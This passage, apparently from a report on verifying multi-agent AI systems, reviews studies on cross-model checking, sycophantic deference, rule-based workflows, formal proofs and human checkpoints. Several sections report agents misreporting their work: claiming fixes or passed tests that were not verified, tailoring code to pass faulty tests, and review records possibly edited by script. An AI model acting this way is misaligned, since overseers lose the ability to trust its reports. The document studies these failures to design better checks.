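*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) provides broader evidence that it helps to have a different model check the work. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of questions and measured "verifier gain", the share of correct answers after the gate minus the share before it. The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers, larger when they checked those of another model in the same family, and largest when they checked those of a model from a different family. Verifiers also accepted more wrong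 answers when the solutions resembled their own, even if the other model came from a different family, so how differently the models solve problems matters as well as which company made them.

These comparisons hold the verifier fixed but not the author. A strong model that checks other families' work will often be checking weaker models, whose errors are easier to spot and whose answers have more room to improve. Differences in ability therefore probably explain some of this gap too. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested verifiers on difficult mathematics and found that the author can matter a great deal. GPT-5 was worse at catching errors in Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers than in its own, while Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker verifier, could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers. But ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap, given how much more readily models accepted their own errors in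 the tests by Jin and colleagues.

Checking with the same model can still help. *VeriHarness* (2026) points out that a verifier with the same weights can compare several attempts, concentrate on one claim, or look up a source the original agent never consulted. These advantages come from giving the verifier new evidence or a narrower job. A new session alone may change little, since copies of a model tend to make the same choices. In one Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently gave their code branches the same name.

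### What the excluded sessions mean

Song audited the records before the final analysis and excluded 44 of the 900 sessions. Fourteen were outside reviews that had crashed or returned unreadable output. The other 30 were one whole run of Opus reviewing its own work in the original session. In that run, 92% of the problem descriptions also appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files, so Song could not confirm that they were the model's unedited output.

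With the doubtful run included, Opus scored 24.5% in its original session, 4.1 points below its score in a new one. Excluding that run reduced the gap to 1.5 points, so much of the apparent benefit of a fresh session came from records that may not have been genuine reviews.

The remaining 330 same-model sessions have no raw output either, because another agent session copied their results into files. Song describes them as unverified. The 42.7% for two Opus reviews and the Opus half of the 56.7% both depend on these records, while the GPT-5.4 records are better documented. The program that matched findings to planted errors may also have favoured GPT-5.4, because it partly compared keywords with Korean descriptions and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the first run were in English. A check on another dataset, which used older models, found a difference of just 0.5 points between mixed and same-model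 pairs, with a confidence interval that included zero. The 14-point gain is a reason to try a mixed pair, but builders shouldn't expect to reproduce it.

### Votes before discussion

If several agents judge the same fix, the simplest way to protect dissent is to record every verdict before any agent sees another's. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), agents gave in to scripted peers who repeated a wrong answer, but their internal activity still represented a premise of the correct answer when they stated the wrong one. This doesn't show that they believed the correct answer, and the causal evidence covers only Qwen models. But if a pipeline recorded only these agents' final verdicts, it would have no sign that they had ever had grounds to disagree.

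Early votes also show a person disagreements between the agents that discussion can erase. They don't help with errors that all the agents share. Skipping discussion entirely would also lose some corrections. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025), discussions rarely overturned a wrong majority, but these reversals contributed more to accuracy than any other kind of change. Discussion is therefore most valuable when a correct minority is under the most pressure to give in.

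Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, model when such reversals are possible. Let $c$ be the rate at which agents withhold dissent, $a$ the rate at which they come to adopt an answer they have stated, and $\gamma$ the net rate at which seeing dissent moves them towards the right answer. Discussion can overturn a wrong initial majority only if $c$ is below

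$$c^* = \frac{\gamma}{\gamma + a}$$

For example, if $\gamma$ is 0.1 and $a$ is 0.3, the withholding rate has to stay below 0.25. In this model, an agent that agrees out of politeness does harm in two ways, because the others don't hear its objection and it may adopt the answer it agreed with. Telling agents not to withhold dissent increased the gain from discussion. This instruction is safer than telling them to resist whatever their peers say, as general scepticism does, because it only asks them to report disagreements they already have.

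A builder can combine the two methods by storing the first verdicts, letting the agents discuss only the fixes they disagree on, and keeping the original objections on record whatever the group decides. This would still miss bad fixes that all the agents accept at the start.

### Assigned critics

When no agent objects, a builder can assign one to argue against the work. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) cites evidence from human teams that a devil's advocate can improve a group's decisions, but also that people who argue for views they do not hold tend to make weaker arguments.

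Language models will at least take the side they are assigned. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2026) altered 501 competition problems so that each asked for a proof of something false. Qwen3-4B, a small model, went along with the false statement 55.5% of the time. When asked instead to prove the opposite, it tried to do so 97.7% of the time. Assigning a model the role of critic can therefore get it to argue against a claim it would otherwise have defended.

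When a critic objects to every fix, its objection alone isn't evidence that a particular fix is wrong. The lone dissenter who helped Llama keep its right answers was always correct, but an assigned critic will sometimes be wrong. The critic's objections are useful only if they point to something another agent can check, such as a function that drops a field.

The agent that weighs the objections also has to judge them well. When Petrov and colleagues had Qwen3-4B choose the best of four of its own responses, the share of responses that accepted the false statement fell by only 5.3 percentage points, although the four included a truthful response much more often than that small drop would suggest. Repeated self-checking reduced the share from 55.5% to 43.1%, and warning both the solver and the verifier about sycophancy reduced it to 32.1%. Since every statement in this test was false, the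 figures don't show how often the warned agents would reject a true theorem.

### Rewriting the question when agents copy

*CONSENSAGENT* (Pitre, Ramakrishnan and Wang, 2025) describes a system meant to interrupt deference as it happens. Several agents answer a question and debate it. A specially trained copy of GPT-4o rewrites the question if most of the agents stop engaging with one another, swap answers, or adopt a peer's answer with a nearly identical explanation. The agents then try again. The final answer depends on how many agents support it, how confident they are and how consistently they have held it.

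The table compares a team of Llama 3, Mistral and GPT-4o agents with GPT-4o working alone, using the best of three prompting methods for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | GPT-4o alone | ConsensAgent team | Team without rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitab (searches with several constraints) | 63% | 80% | 63% |
| CLUTRR (family relationships) | 50% | 62% | 42% |
| HotpotQA (questions needing several facts) | 64% | 60% | 54% |
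| Ethics (moral judgements) | 71% | 78% | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94% | 96% | 88% |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 59% | 77% | 43% |

The full system beat GPT-4o on five of the six benchmarks. With debate but no rewriting, the team did no better than its strongest member, GPT-4o, on any of the six.

Pitre and colleagues report that sycophancy fell by 7% to 30%, but that may not be why accuracy rose. The rewriter is given only the original question, not the discussion, so it cannot respond to whatever the agents copied. It expands a prompt of about 30 words to about 100, adding steps and removing distractions. For a question about whether it was ethical to put metal pieces into a washing machine, the rewriter added an instruction to ask whether the agents had considered the damage to the machine, which nearly gives away the answer. GPT-4o working alone might have improved as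 much with the rewritten question, but the main comparisons don't include that test.

Most of the cases that the sycophancy measure counts are quick agreements on a wrong answer with nearly identical explanations, so anything that makes agents more accurate also makes them look less sycophantic. Yao and colleagues object that the method treats sycophancy as purely harmful, when it might also help agents adopt correct answers from their peers.

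The rewriter's training relies on questions with a single known right answer, so it is hard to use for code review, where many fixes can be correct. The most useful lesson for a pipeline may be that some apparent disagreements come from an unclear task. When Pitre and colleagues examined wrong answers and failures to agree, they attributed 50% to misunderstandings of the prompt and 40% to ambiguous instructions.

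### Stopping when the evidence stops changing

Agents also need a rule for when to stop checking. Their stated confidence is an unreliable guide because it tends to rise during debate whether or not the answer is right. Petrov and colleagues also found that choosing the most confident of 16 responses did not make false proofs noticeably rarer.

Eze (2026), in *Beyond Self-Critique*, proposes a rule based on changes in the evidence. The system, VerifyAgent, checks research hypotheses against published papers. One model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, plays three roles. An Advocate looks for support, a Skeptic looks for problems, and an Arbitrator labels each claim as supported, contested, refuted or unknown. The Advocate and Skeptic work without seeing each other's arguments, and every supported claim needs a quotation from a paper. After each round, the system calculates

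$$\Delta B = \frac{\text{number of claims whose label or confidence changed}}{\text{number of claims in the longer of the two lists}}$$

where the two lists are the claims before and after the round. It stops when $\Delta B$ falls below 0.10. With 20 claims, it would continue if three changed and stop if only one did.

The rule is less tied to evidence than it sounds. A shift of more than 0.10 in the model's stated confidence counts as a change, and the labels are a model's judgement. The system also matches claims by exact wording and ignores any it has added, dropped or rephrased, so it could replace most of its claims and still record no change.

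In tests on 40 hypotheses, VerifyAgent made 8.3 model calls on average, compared with 19.5 for a version that always ran three rounds. But 36 of the 40 runs stopped after the first round. The system asks the researcher questions after each round, and in these tests it always received the same automatic reply, which said there was no more context. With no new information, the labels stayed the same and the rule ended the run. A version that always stopped after one round needed 8.0 calls, so these tests provide little evidence about whether the rule continues when more checking is worthwhile. By Eze's own definition, which counts a stop as premature if more than 30% of the claims remain unresolved, 77.5% of the runs stopped too early. The version that always ran three rounds did no better, at 85.0%.

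The opposing roles helped only slightly. VerifyAgent marked 22.0% of claims as contested, a single critic marked 20.1%, and a debate between agents with identical instructions marked 15.4%. Unsupported claims made up 21.7% of VerifyAgent's output and 25.9% of the single critic's, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.61). Eze did not test a team of different models, so the study can't show whether opposing roles can replace model independence.

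### A search by 45 agents

Anthropic reports a more successful use of peer review. It gave 45 agents the same instruction to find security vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. Each had its own virtual machine, and all shared a forum where they coordinated and reviewed one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent decided whether each submission was new and valid. The team ran on Claude Mythos Preview and found 266 vulnerabilities using 27 million tokens. Agents that worked separately on assigned parts of the code found 21 using 6.5 million.

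That is about 100,000 tokens per vulnerability for the team and 310,000 for the separate agents. But about half of the team's findings came from outside the core directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods used roughly the same number of tokens per vulnerability, so freedom to choose where to search seems to explain most of the difference. The team found far more vulnerabilities overall, but only 12 of the 21 that the separate agents found.

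The experiment shows that a large team can work productively with peer review and an arbiter. Anthropic did not run the same team without them, so the experiment doesn't show how much either contributed. Anthropic also doesn't report how many submissions the peers or the arbiter rejected, or how many accepted submissions were wrong. The 266 would include any false reports the arbiter accepted.

The task was also unusually forgiving because, as Anthropic points out, one agent that misses a bug doesn't undermine another agent's work. In the online shop, the approver relies on the reviewer and customers rely on both, so a missed bug does direct harm.

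### Extra checks or one stronger model

Any of these designs is worth using only if it helps more than spending the same money on a better reviewer. Pitre and colleagues found that a debate between two agents took about three times as much computation as a single agent. Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute much of the computation in debates to reading, because every agent has to process its peers' reasoning again in each round.

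More elaborate reviews can also find fewer defects. Farrag ran Google's five-stage review, which combines several specialised readers' findings into one report. It took 9.0 minutes and found 44.9% of the planted defects, while a single fresh reviewer took 1.8 minutes and found 50.4%. Combining three single reviews found 54.4% and was still faster than the five-stage review. However, someone would have to read about 69 findings, including duplicates, instead of about 21 in the five-stage report, so some of the work would move from the machine to a person.

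A stronger model can improve results more than a better arrangement of agents. Using Anthropic's team design, Mythos Preview found 266 vulnerabilities and Claude Opus 4.8 found 41. In Song's experiment, one review by GPT-5.4 matched two by Opus. However, Song compared equal numbers of reviews rather than equal spending, and has no cost figures for either model.

The gate arithmetic gives a rough way to choose between one stronger reviewer and two reviewers like the current one. Suppose the shop's reviewer accepts 30% of wrong fixes and a stronger one costs twice as much. If two copies of the current reviewer have verdicts on wrong fixes with a correlation of 0.3, both will accept the same wrong fix 15.3% of the time. The stronger reviewer is the better purchase if it accepts a smaller share of wrong fixes than that and rejects no more right fixes than the pair does. If the shop could instead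 add an equally good reviewer from another company whose errors were fully independent, the pair would accept 9% of wrong fixes, and the stronger reviewer would have to accept fewer than that. Pairs that include a real outside reviewer probably fall between 9% and 15.3%, and the shop can measure this by testing candidates on a sample of its own author's known mistakes.

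## Rule-based flows and checks that do not depend on an agent's opinion

Every remedy so far depends on one model's opinion of another's work. A builder can also hand part of the decision to ordinary code. In a rule-based flow, code sets the order of the steps and the conditions for passing each one, and the models only do the work inside the steps.

### Who decides what happens next

In many agent systems, a model chooses each action based on the result of the last one and decides when the task is finished. Such an agent may loop, skip a required step or act before checking a precondition, as *Automated Safety Analysis for Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out. The alternative is a workflow, a fixed graph in code that routes work between agents and blocks irreversible actions until their conditions are met.

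*LLM-as-Code* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of fetching eight web pages, summarising each and writing a report. A model that decides the order of the steps may fetch the first page twice, miss the fifth or stop early. A three-line loop goes through every page once and calls the model only for the summaries. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, but the risk still grows with the length of the task. A model that makes the right choice 99% of the time gets through 20 choices without a mistake about 82% of the time.

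Qi and colleagues report that agents also sometimes declare a problem solved before the verifier has run. Telling an agent in its prompt to run the tests first doesn't guarantee that it will, but the release function can be coded to stop with an error if there is no test result.

Their agent, built this way on Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 86.8% of the tasks on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computer use, in 15 steps. The public leaderboard lists 72.1% for the same model with up to 100 steps. The two systems may differ in other ways, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving control into code.

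### The online shop as a rule-based flow

In the online shop, a rule-based flow for the double-charging bug could work like this:

1. The system gives the writer agent the bug report and the code. The writer must return its change in a fixed format that lists the edited files and the bug they address. The system sends back anything else.
2. The system applies the change to a clean copy of the shop and runs the tests itself. One test pays for an order, reloads the page and checks that the card shows exactly one charge. The result goes into a log that no agent can edit, along with a fingerprint of the exact code tested.
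3. If a test fails, the writer receives the error message and tries again. After three failed attempts, the flow stops and calls a person.
4. If the tests pass, the reviewer and the approver each read the change in a new session and return "accept" or "reject", with the lines they object to. Neither sees the other's verdict.
5. The release function reads the log. It releases the fix only if the tests passed and both agents accepted, all for the same fingerprint.

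The hand-offs are typed, meaning each message has fixed fields for specific kinds of data. There is no field for the writer's assurance that the fix works, so the reviewer never sees it. A free-text comment field would let the writer include it. The fingerprint prevents an agent from editing code that has already passed.

The limit on attempts matters because a writer that keeps trying may eventually get bad code through. Suppose the writer can't fix a bug, but each attempt has a 10% chance of producing a wrong fix that passes the tests. The chance that a wrong fix gets through is 27% with three attempts and 88% with 20.

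### What tests resist and what they miss

The reload test counts charges. Its result is the same however certain the author sounds and however many agents have approved the fix, so deference cannot affect it. It also makes no estimate of its own reliability, so it can't be overconfident, though the people who read its result still can be. Because the system ran the tests, the approver no longer has to rely on a reviewer's claim to have run them.

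Running code also checks it in a different form from the one the author wrote. Meiklejohn calls this a modality shift and argues that rereading code is a much weaker check than running it or looking at a screenshot of the result. But an author that misunderstood the bug report can misread the screenshot for the same reason, so he goes too far in saying that the same mistake can't happen twice this way.

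The tests still miss every bug they don't exercise, such as one that appears only when two customers pay at the same moment. Rerunning them doesn't help, because the same wrong fixes would normally pass again.

A reviewer agent can catch some of the wrong fixes that the tests miss. Suppose the tests stop 400 of the shop's 500 wrong fixes and pass all 500 right ones, so that 83.3% of the fixes that pass are right. If a reviewer then accepts all the right fixes and 30% of the remaining wrong ones, that share rises to 94.3%. If the remaining bugs are subtle and the reviewer accepts half of the wrong fixes, the share rises to 90.9%.

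### Ten claimed fixes in a working system

Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, compared claims with code on AITRAP, a platform where 19 agents share solutions to problems. A coordinating agent regularly announced repairs to the platform and marked them as passed. The 179 announcements they examined covered 18 distinct fixes, 10 of which named a change to a particular file.

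Lei and Lei checked these 10 announcements with fixed rules. In 6 cases, the named file contained the protective code that the agent said it had added. Eight announcements gave enough detail for someone else to look for the fix, but for 4 of those 8, the named file did not contain the code.

The four failures are less alarming than they sound, because Lei and Lei's breakdown doesn't identify any fix that was missing altogether. Two fixes were in a different file from the one announced. A third was in a file with the right name, but in a directory that the search did not cover. The fourth was in the named file, and Lei and Lei could not reproduce their own verdict that it was missing.

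Another rule required the file to have changed at or after the announcement, and 7 of the 10 passed. But an honest agent repairs the file before announcing it, so its work would fail this rule unless someone edited the file again.

Ten cases can't establish how often agents make false claims. The 95% confidence interval around 6 out of 10 runs from 26% to 88%, all the claims came from one system, and one of the authors operated the agent that made them. The rules also checked only whether code was present, not whether it worked. The study is better evidence that mechanical checks need checking too, since a wrong search path can produce a false verdict just as a careless reviewer can. A builder should record each rule and the exact files it covers so that someone else can repeat the check.

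### Writing the pass conditions before the work

Someone has to write the tests, and for a new task they may not exist yet. In verification-aware planning, a planner model splits the task into steps and attaches pass conditions to each one before any work begins. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) presents VeriMAP, a system that does this. Its planner writes the conditions as Python code where it can, and otherwise as plain-language instructions for a verifier model. It also specifies the names and format of the data that pass between steps.

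A step passes only if it meets every condition. After three failed attempts, the planner reads the record and writes a new plan, and the system stops after five rounds. The main tests used two models that are now old, with GPT-4.1 as the planner and the cheaper GPT-4o-mini carrying out the steps.

The table compares VeriMAP with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a similar team whose verifier received no specific conditions. The last two columns show how often the final answer was wrong but had passed.

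| Benchmark | One agent: right | General verifier: right | VeriMAP: right | General verifier: wrong but passed | VeriMAP: wrong but passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHopRAG (questions about news) | 68.4% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 18.8% | 21.2% |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 90.2% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 13.5% | 2.1% |
| BigCodeBench-Hard (harder programs) | 36.5% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 71.6% | 23.0% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 91.8% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 12.8% | 6.4% |
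| Olympiads (competition mathematics) | 40.8% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 65.4% | 55.4% |

VeriMAP did best on all five benchmarks, although it beat the single agent on the harder programs by only three tasks out of 74. The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks, not of wrong answers. On the harder programs, the general verifier's team got 71.6% of tasks wrong, and the verifier accepted every program, right or wrong.

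That also explains why replanning did not help this team. Nothing failed, so the team never had a reason to write a new plan. Replanning did raise VeriMAP's accuracy on the same benchmark, from 31.1% to 40.5%. VeriMAP accepted only about 39% of its wrong programs, but it also rejected more than half of its correct ones.

On competition mathematics, about 94% of VeriMAP's wrong final answers had passed its checks, compared with 92% for the general verifier. VeriMAP let fewer wrong answers through because it produced fewer, not because its checks caught a larger share. Both systems keep trying until something passes, so these figures overstate the false-accept rate of a single check, but a pass on these problems was still very weak evidence that the answer was correct.

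Checking a specific condition can catch errors that a general review misses. In one competition problem, the agent had to find a value of $x$ that never solves an equation, whatever the value of a second unknown. It answered 2 and −2, but −2 always solves the equation. The general verifier saw only the previous step and accepted both. VeriMAP's planner also passed along the original equation and wrote a Python check that caught the error.

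VeriMAP depends heavily on its planner. It correctly answered 64.6% of the news questions with Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, while the same model working alone correctly answered 84.4%.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics offers the strongest checks of this kind. In Lean, a programming language, an author can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how sure they were.

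On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. The next day it withdrew three. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) counted 14 more proofs that needed repairs, which they consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

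None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician's blog post. About 45% of the 722 did. OpenAI had warned in its notes, quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". The withdrawals alone are weak evidence for Lean, though, because a single error caused all three, and an error placed at random would probably have landed in a paper without code. The better reason to trust the checked proofs is that Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow.

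What Lean guarantees is that the proof establishes the formal statement. Someone still has to confirm that the formal statement is the intended theorem. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n \quad \text{for all natural numbers } a, b, c \text{ and all } n \geq 3$$

In Lean, the natural numbers include 0, and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, so this statement is false. Lean accepts it as well-formed but would reject any proof of it. Accidentally contradictory assumptions are more dangerous, because they make the theorem easy to prove even though it applies to no case.

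For around 38 of the 290 OpenAI results with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code verifies the proof of the conjecture.

Confirming the statement can be quick or very slow. One manuscript takes 199 pages to prove that a large region contains no zeros of the Riemann zeta function. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement of this result takes nine lines and uses the standard library's definition of the function, so there is little room for a mistake. But stating the Hodge conjecture took more than 10,000 lines on top of that library, because the library lacked the definitions it needed.

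Someone also has to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he would not vouch for the 13 million lines until he had compiled them himself, which took a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

A valid formal proof doesn't guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true claim about a cubic polynomial with a proof that factorised it wrongly. When asked to translate the argument into Lean, the model silently corrected the factors and returned a valid proof. They also found that OpenAI's written proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, contains a stronger estimate than the matching part of its Lean code. The Lean proof shows that the theorem is correct, but Lean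 did not check the stronger written estimate, which readers may rely on. Similarly, the shop's tests check the fix but not the author's explanation of it, which a later agent may read and trust.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, reject automated proof more broadly, on grounds of specification, regress and utility. They argue that people should believe a theorem only after others have read, criticised and absorbed it. Specification is the problem of stating the right theorem, which no checker solves. Regress is the question of what checks the checker, a fair question since Lean has had a bug that could have let a false proof through. But many people use and examine the same checker, while each new verdict from an agent has to be scrutinised separately. The utility objection matters less to the shop, which mainly needs the fix to work.

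### When passing the test is not enough

Software tests are far less complete than formal proofs. Lwin and Kumar (2026), in *Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization*, had models translate old business programs from COBOL to Python and checked the results with a standard test suite. They warn that a translation can pass while containing errors that no test triggers. A translation can also pass more checks without being more faithful to the original. In the suite's debugging module, the original programs passed 42 of 388 checks and the translations passed more than 100. However, people can see what tests cover, and when a bug escapes, developers can add a test to catch it in future.

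An agent can also pass the test without serving the test's purpose. If the reload test required only that nobody pays twice, a page that charged nobody would pass. In Vaid's experiments, agents tailored their code to a faulty test, and an automatic check accepted the code. The shop can make this harder by keeping the test files out of the writer's reach, holding back some tests and requiring exactly one charge. Even then, code that passes may not do what the owner wants, which is one reason to keep the reviewer.

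If the same model writes the code and the tests, both can contain the same misunderstanding. Suppose the model thinks the shop should block any second payment by the same customer within an hour. Its test would confirm that the second payment fails, and the shop would turn away customers who wanted to buy two things. The system can automatically check that a new test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This exposes tests that detect nothing, but the mistaken test would pass the check. A person or a different model has to compare the test with the request, though there is often much less to read than if they reviewed the code.

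For some tasks, nobody can write such a test. VeriMAP's planner wrote about 14 checks in code for each of the harder programming tasks, but only one for every four news questions. Its other checks were plain-language instructions to a model, so they depended on that model's opinion. The news questions were also the only benchmark on which planned checks let more wrong answers through than the general verifier did. Code can still check parts of an open-ended answer, such as whether a quotation appears in the cited source, but it can't determine whether the quotation supports the conclusion.

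Fixing the order of work also gives up some flexibility. Lwin and Kumar kept the models, prompts and tools the same and changed only whether code or the model controlled the steps. With all three models they tested, the fixed order had slightly higher average accuracy on the tests (96.6% against 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5) and did better in the worst runs. But the share of translations that passed every test was 1.6 to 3.4 percentage points higher when the model was in control, so a gate that requires every test to pass would accept slightly more of that system's work. In the most expensive category, each successful translation cost about $40 with the fixed order and more than $140 with the model in control, so a builder using the fixed order could afford to retry the failures.

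Adding rules doesn't always make agents consistent. *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) cites tests in which fixed states, forced tool choice and output validation had mixed effects on whether repeated runs gave the same result.

Qi and colleagues reply that code need not fix every action in advance. A model can choose the next stage from a list, or explore a security problem freely inside a loop while code controls the loop's length and stopping conditions. They accept that a model may be better than code at directing open-ended research or brainstorming, where nobody knows the steps beforehand. The shop could let its writer investigate a bug in any order and still run the same tests before every release.

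## Human checkpoints: where to place them and what they catch

Tests can confirm that a fix charges the customer once, but not that it does what the shop's owner wanted, and a reviewer agent may miss the difference too. Many pipelines therefore add a human checkpoint, a point at which work stops until a person approves it. How much a checkpoint catches depends on two shares:

$$\text{share of wrong work caught} = r \times d$$

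Here $r$ is the share of wrong work that reaches the person, and $d$ is the share of that work that the person recognises as wrong. If half of the shop's wrong fixes reach a person, and the person recognises 60% of those as wrong, the checkpoint catches 30% of all the wrong fixes.

Builders have four main ways to decide what the person sees.

| Type of review | What the person sees | Wrong work that reaches the person | Main weakness |
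|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every item | Everything | All of it | Attention thins as volume grows |
| Review by sample | A random share, such as 10% | The same share | Most errors go out unseen |
| Review triggered by risk | Listed kinds of work, such as refunds | Errors in the listed kinds | Errors outside the list |
| Review triggered by doubt | Work the agent is unsure about | Errors the agent doubts | Confident errors |

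A person can also review work after its release. This doesn't delay the release, but a mistake may reach customers before anyone notices it.

### Calling a person when the agent has doubts

A doubt trigger, which calls a person when an agent is unsure, can make the best use of that person's time only if agents know when they are likely to be wrong. When Kaddour and colleagues had agents judge finished patches, however, the agents gave 72% of the failed ones at least a 70% chance of success. If a person had been called only for patches rated below 70%, even a perfect reviewer would have missed those failures, because only the other 28% would have been sent for review.

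Across the three models, about 84 of 300 patches worked and 216 failed. The rule would have released about 156 of the failures (72%) without human review. Even if it had also released all 84 working patches, only 35% of the unreviewed patches would have worked. Asking the agents to look for bugs cut the share of failures released to 45%. About 97 failures would still have been released, and at most 46% of the unreviewed patches would have worked.

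If the agents were calibrated, the owner could set the threshold by deciding how many failures she could tolerate. But these agents were barely more confident in good patches than in bad ones, so recalibrating them would have pushed nearly every estimate below 70%, and the rule would have sent almost every patch to the person. A threshold that sent only 30% of patches would have caught few more failures than picking 30% at random. A doubt trigger needs calibration to send the right amount of work, but it will send the work most likely to be wrong only if the agents are also less confident in bad work than in good work.

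### Triggers that ignore confidence

Ordinary code can stop a pipeline for human review whenever an agent tries to do something on a fixed list, such as deleting customer records or changing the payment page, however confident the agent is. This trigger limits damage more than it finds errors. If the list covers 10% of the shop's fixes, and errors are equally common in the rest, only 10% of the wrong fixes reach the person. But if the fixes on the list could cause 80% of the possible losses, reviewing them is still worth the person's time.

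*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a report for the Australian government, recommends a version of this. Automated policy would handle low-risk, reversible actions, and people would still review actions that are high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence. Using low confidence to trigger review has the same problem as doubt triggers. Using novelty or impact can have it too, if an agent decides what counts as novel or high-impact.

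Another option is to call in a person when checks disagree. Before the work began, the three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested predicted the same outcome on 87% of tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. Out of 100 tasks, a rule that called in a person only when the models disagreed would have sent that person 13 tasks and missed about 76 where the models agreed on a wrong answer. When the agents looked for bugs in the finished patches, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were correct on 38% of those. The same rule would then have sent 56 tasks to the person and missed about 27 where the agents agreed on a wrong answer.

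This comparison shows how little agreement can mean when every model is overconfident. It isn't a clean test of several reviewers on one patch, because each model judged its own attempts. It also changes both the prompt and the stage at which the agents gave their estimates. Disagreement works better as a trigger for human review when the checks are more independent, because fewer wrong fixes then pass both checks.

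Random audits catch few errors, but they can measure how many the other checks miss. After one gate, the shop has 650 accepted fixes, of which 150 are wrong. A person who carefully checks a random 65 will find about 15 wrong ones. That removes only a tenth of the errors, but it lets the owner estimate that roughly 23% of accepted fixes are bad, which she can't learn from the verifier's own records. A random sample also tends to include each kind of error the verifier misses in proportion to how often it occurs, although the person will only catch those they can recognise.

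A small random audit is therefore worth keeping alongside any other trigger. If it keeps finding errors in one kind of work, the owner can add that kind to the list.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough scrutiny. Like deference between agents, it makes a checkpoint catch fewer errors. Suppose the shop's owner would recognise 80% of wrong fixes on her own, but drops half of her objections when she sees that two agents have approved. She then catches 40% of the wrong fixes.

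Reid and colleagues describe how human review can get worse as the volume of work rises. Reviewers stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they don't notice when the output is wrong. Repeated requests for approval wear them down until they approve by reflex, and they may eventually lose the skills that made their review useful. These problems don't show up in a log of approvals, because careful and reflexive approvals look the same there.

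A high rate of agreement between people and an AI system is similarly hard to interpret. Utah has been running a pilot in which an AI system from Doctronic recommends whether to renew prescriptions. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases in the first five months, and physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. That could mean the system was usually right, or that the physicians usually deferred to it.

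In the other 9% of cases, the first physician asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered renewal appropriate in 97% of all cases, so the second physician overruled about two-thirds of the objections. The first physicians were clearly not approving everything, but these figures don't show whether they were overcautious or the second physicians were too ready to accept the recommendation. The sample was also small, and the physicians reported the data.

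A better test would give physicians the same cases with and without the system's recommendation, and include some recommendations known to be wrong. Automation bias would show up as more wrong approvals among the physicians who saw the recommendation.

AI can also influence a review before the person reaches a verdict. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79% of surveyed developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. If the AI's explanation leaves out a bug that the reviewer agent missed, the person may miss it too.

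89% of the developers said they checked whether the AI's review comments were valid, so they were not simply trusting it. But checking its comments catches only false alarms and misses any bugs the AI didn't mention. The shop's owner could get a more independent check by reading the request and the change and writing down her verdict before opening the agents' reviews.

### What happened to review when output doubled

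Human reviewers at a checkpoint also have to keep up with the amount of work agents produce. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025.

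The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests. The median length of a change also rose from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that included a written comment | 39% | 21% |
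| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

The shares understate the growth in pull requests without human review because the total number of pull requests also grew so much. If the earlier period had 100 pull requests, about 11 had no human review. The later period would then have had about 99 without human review, a ninefold increase, assuming the shares and volumes cover the same months.

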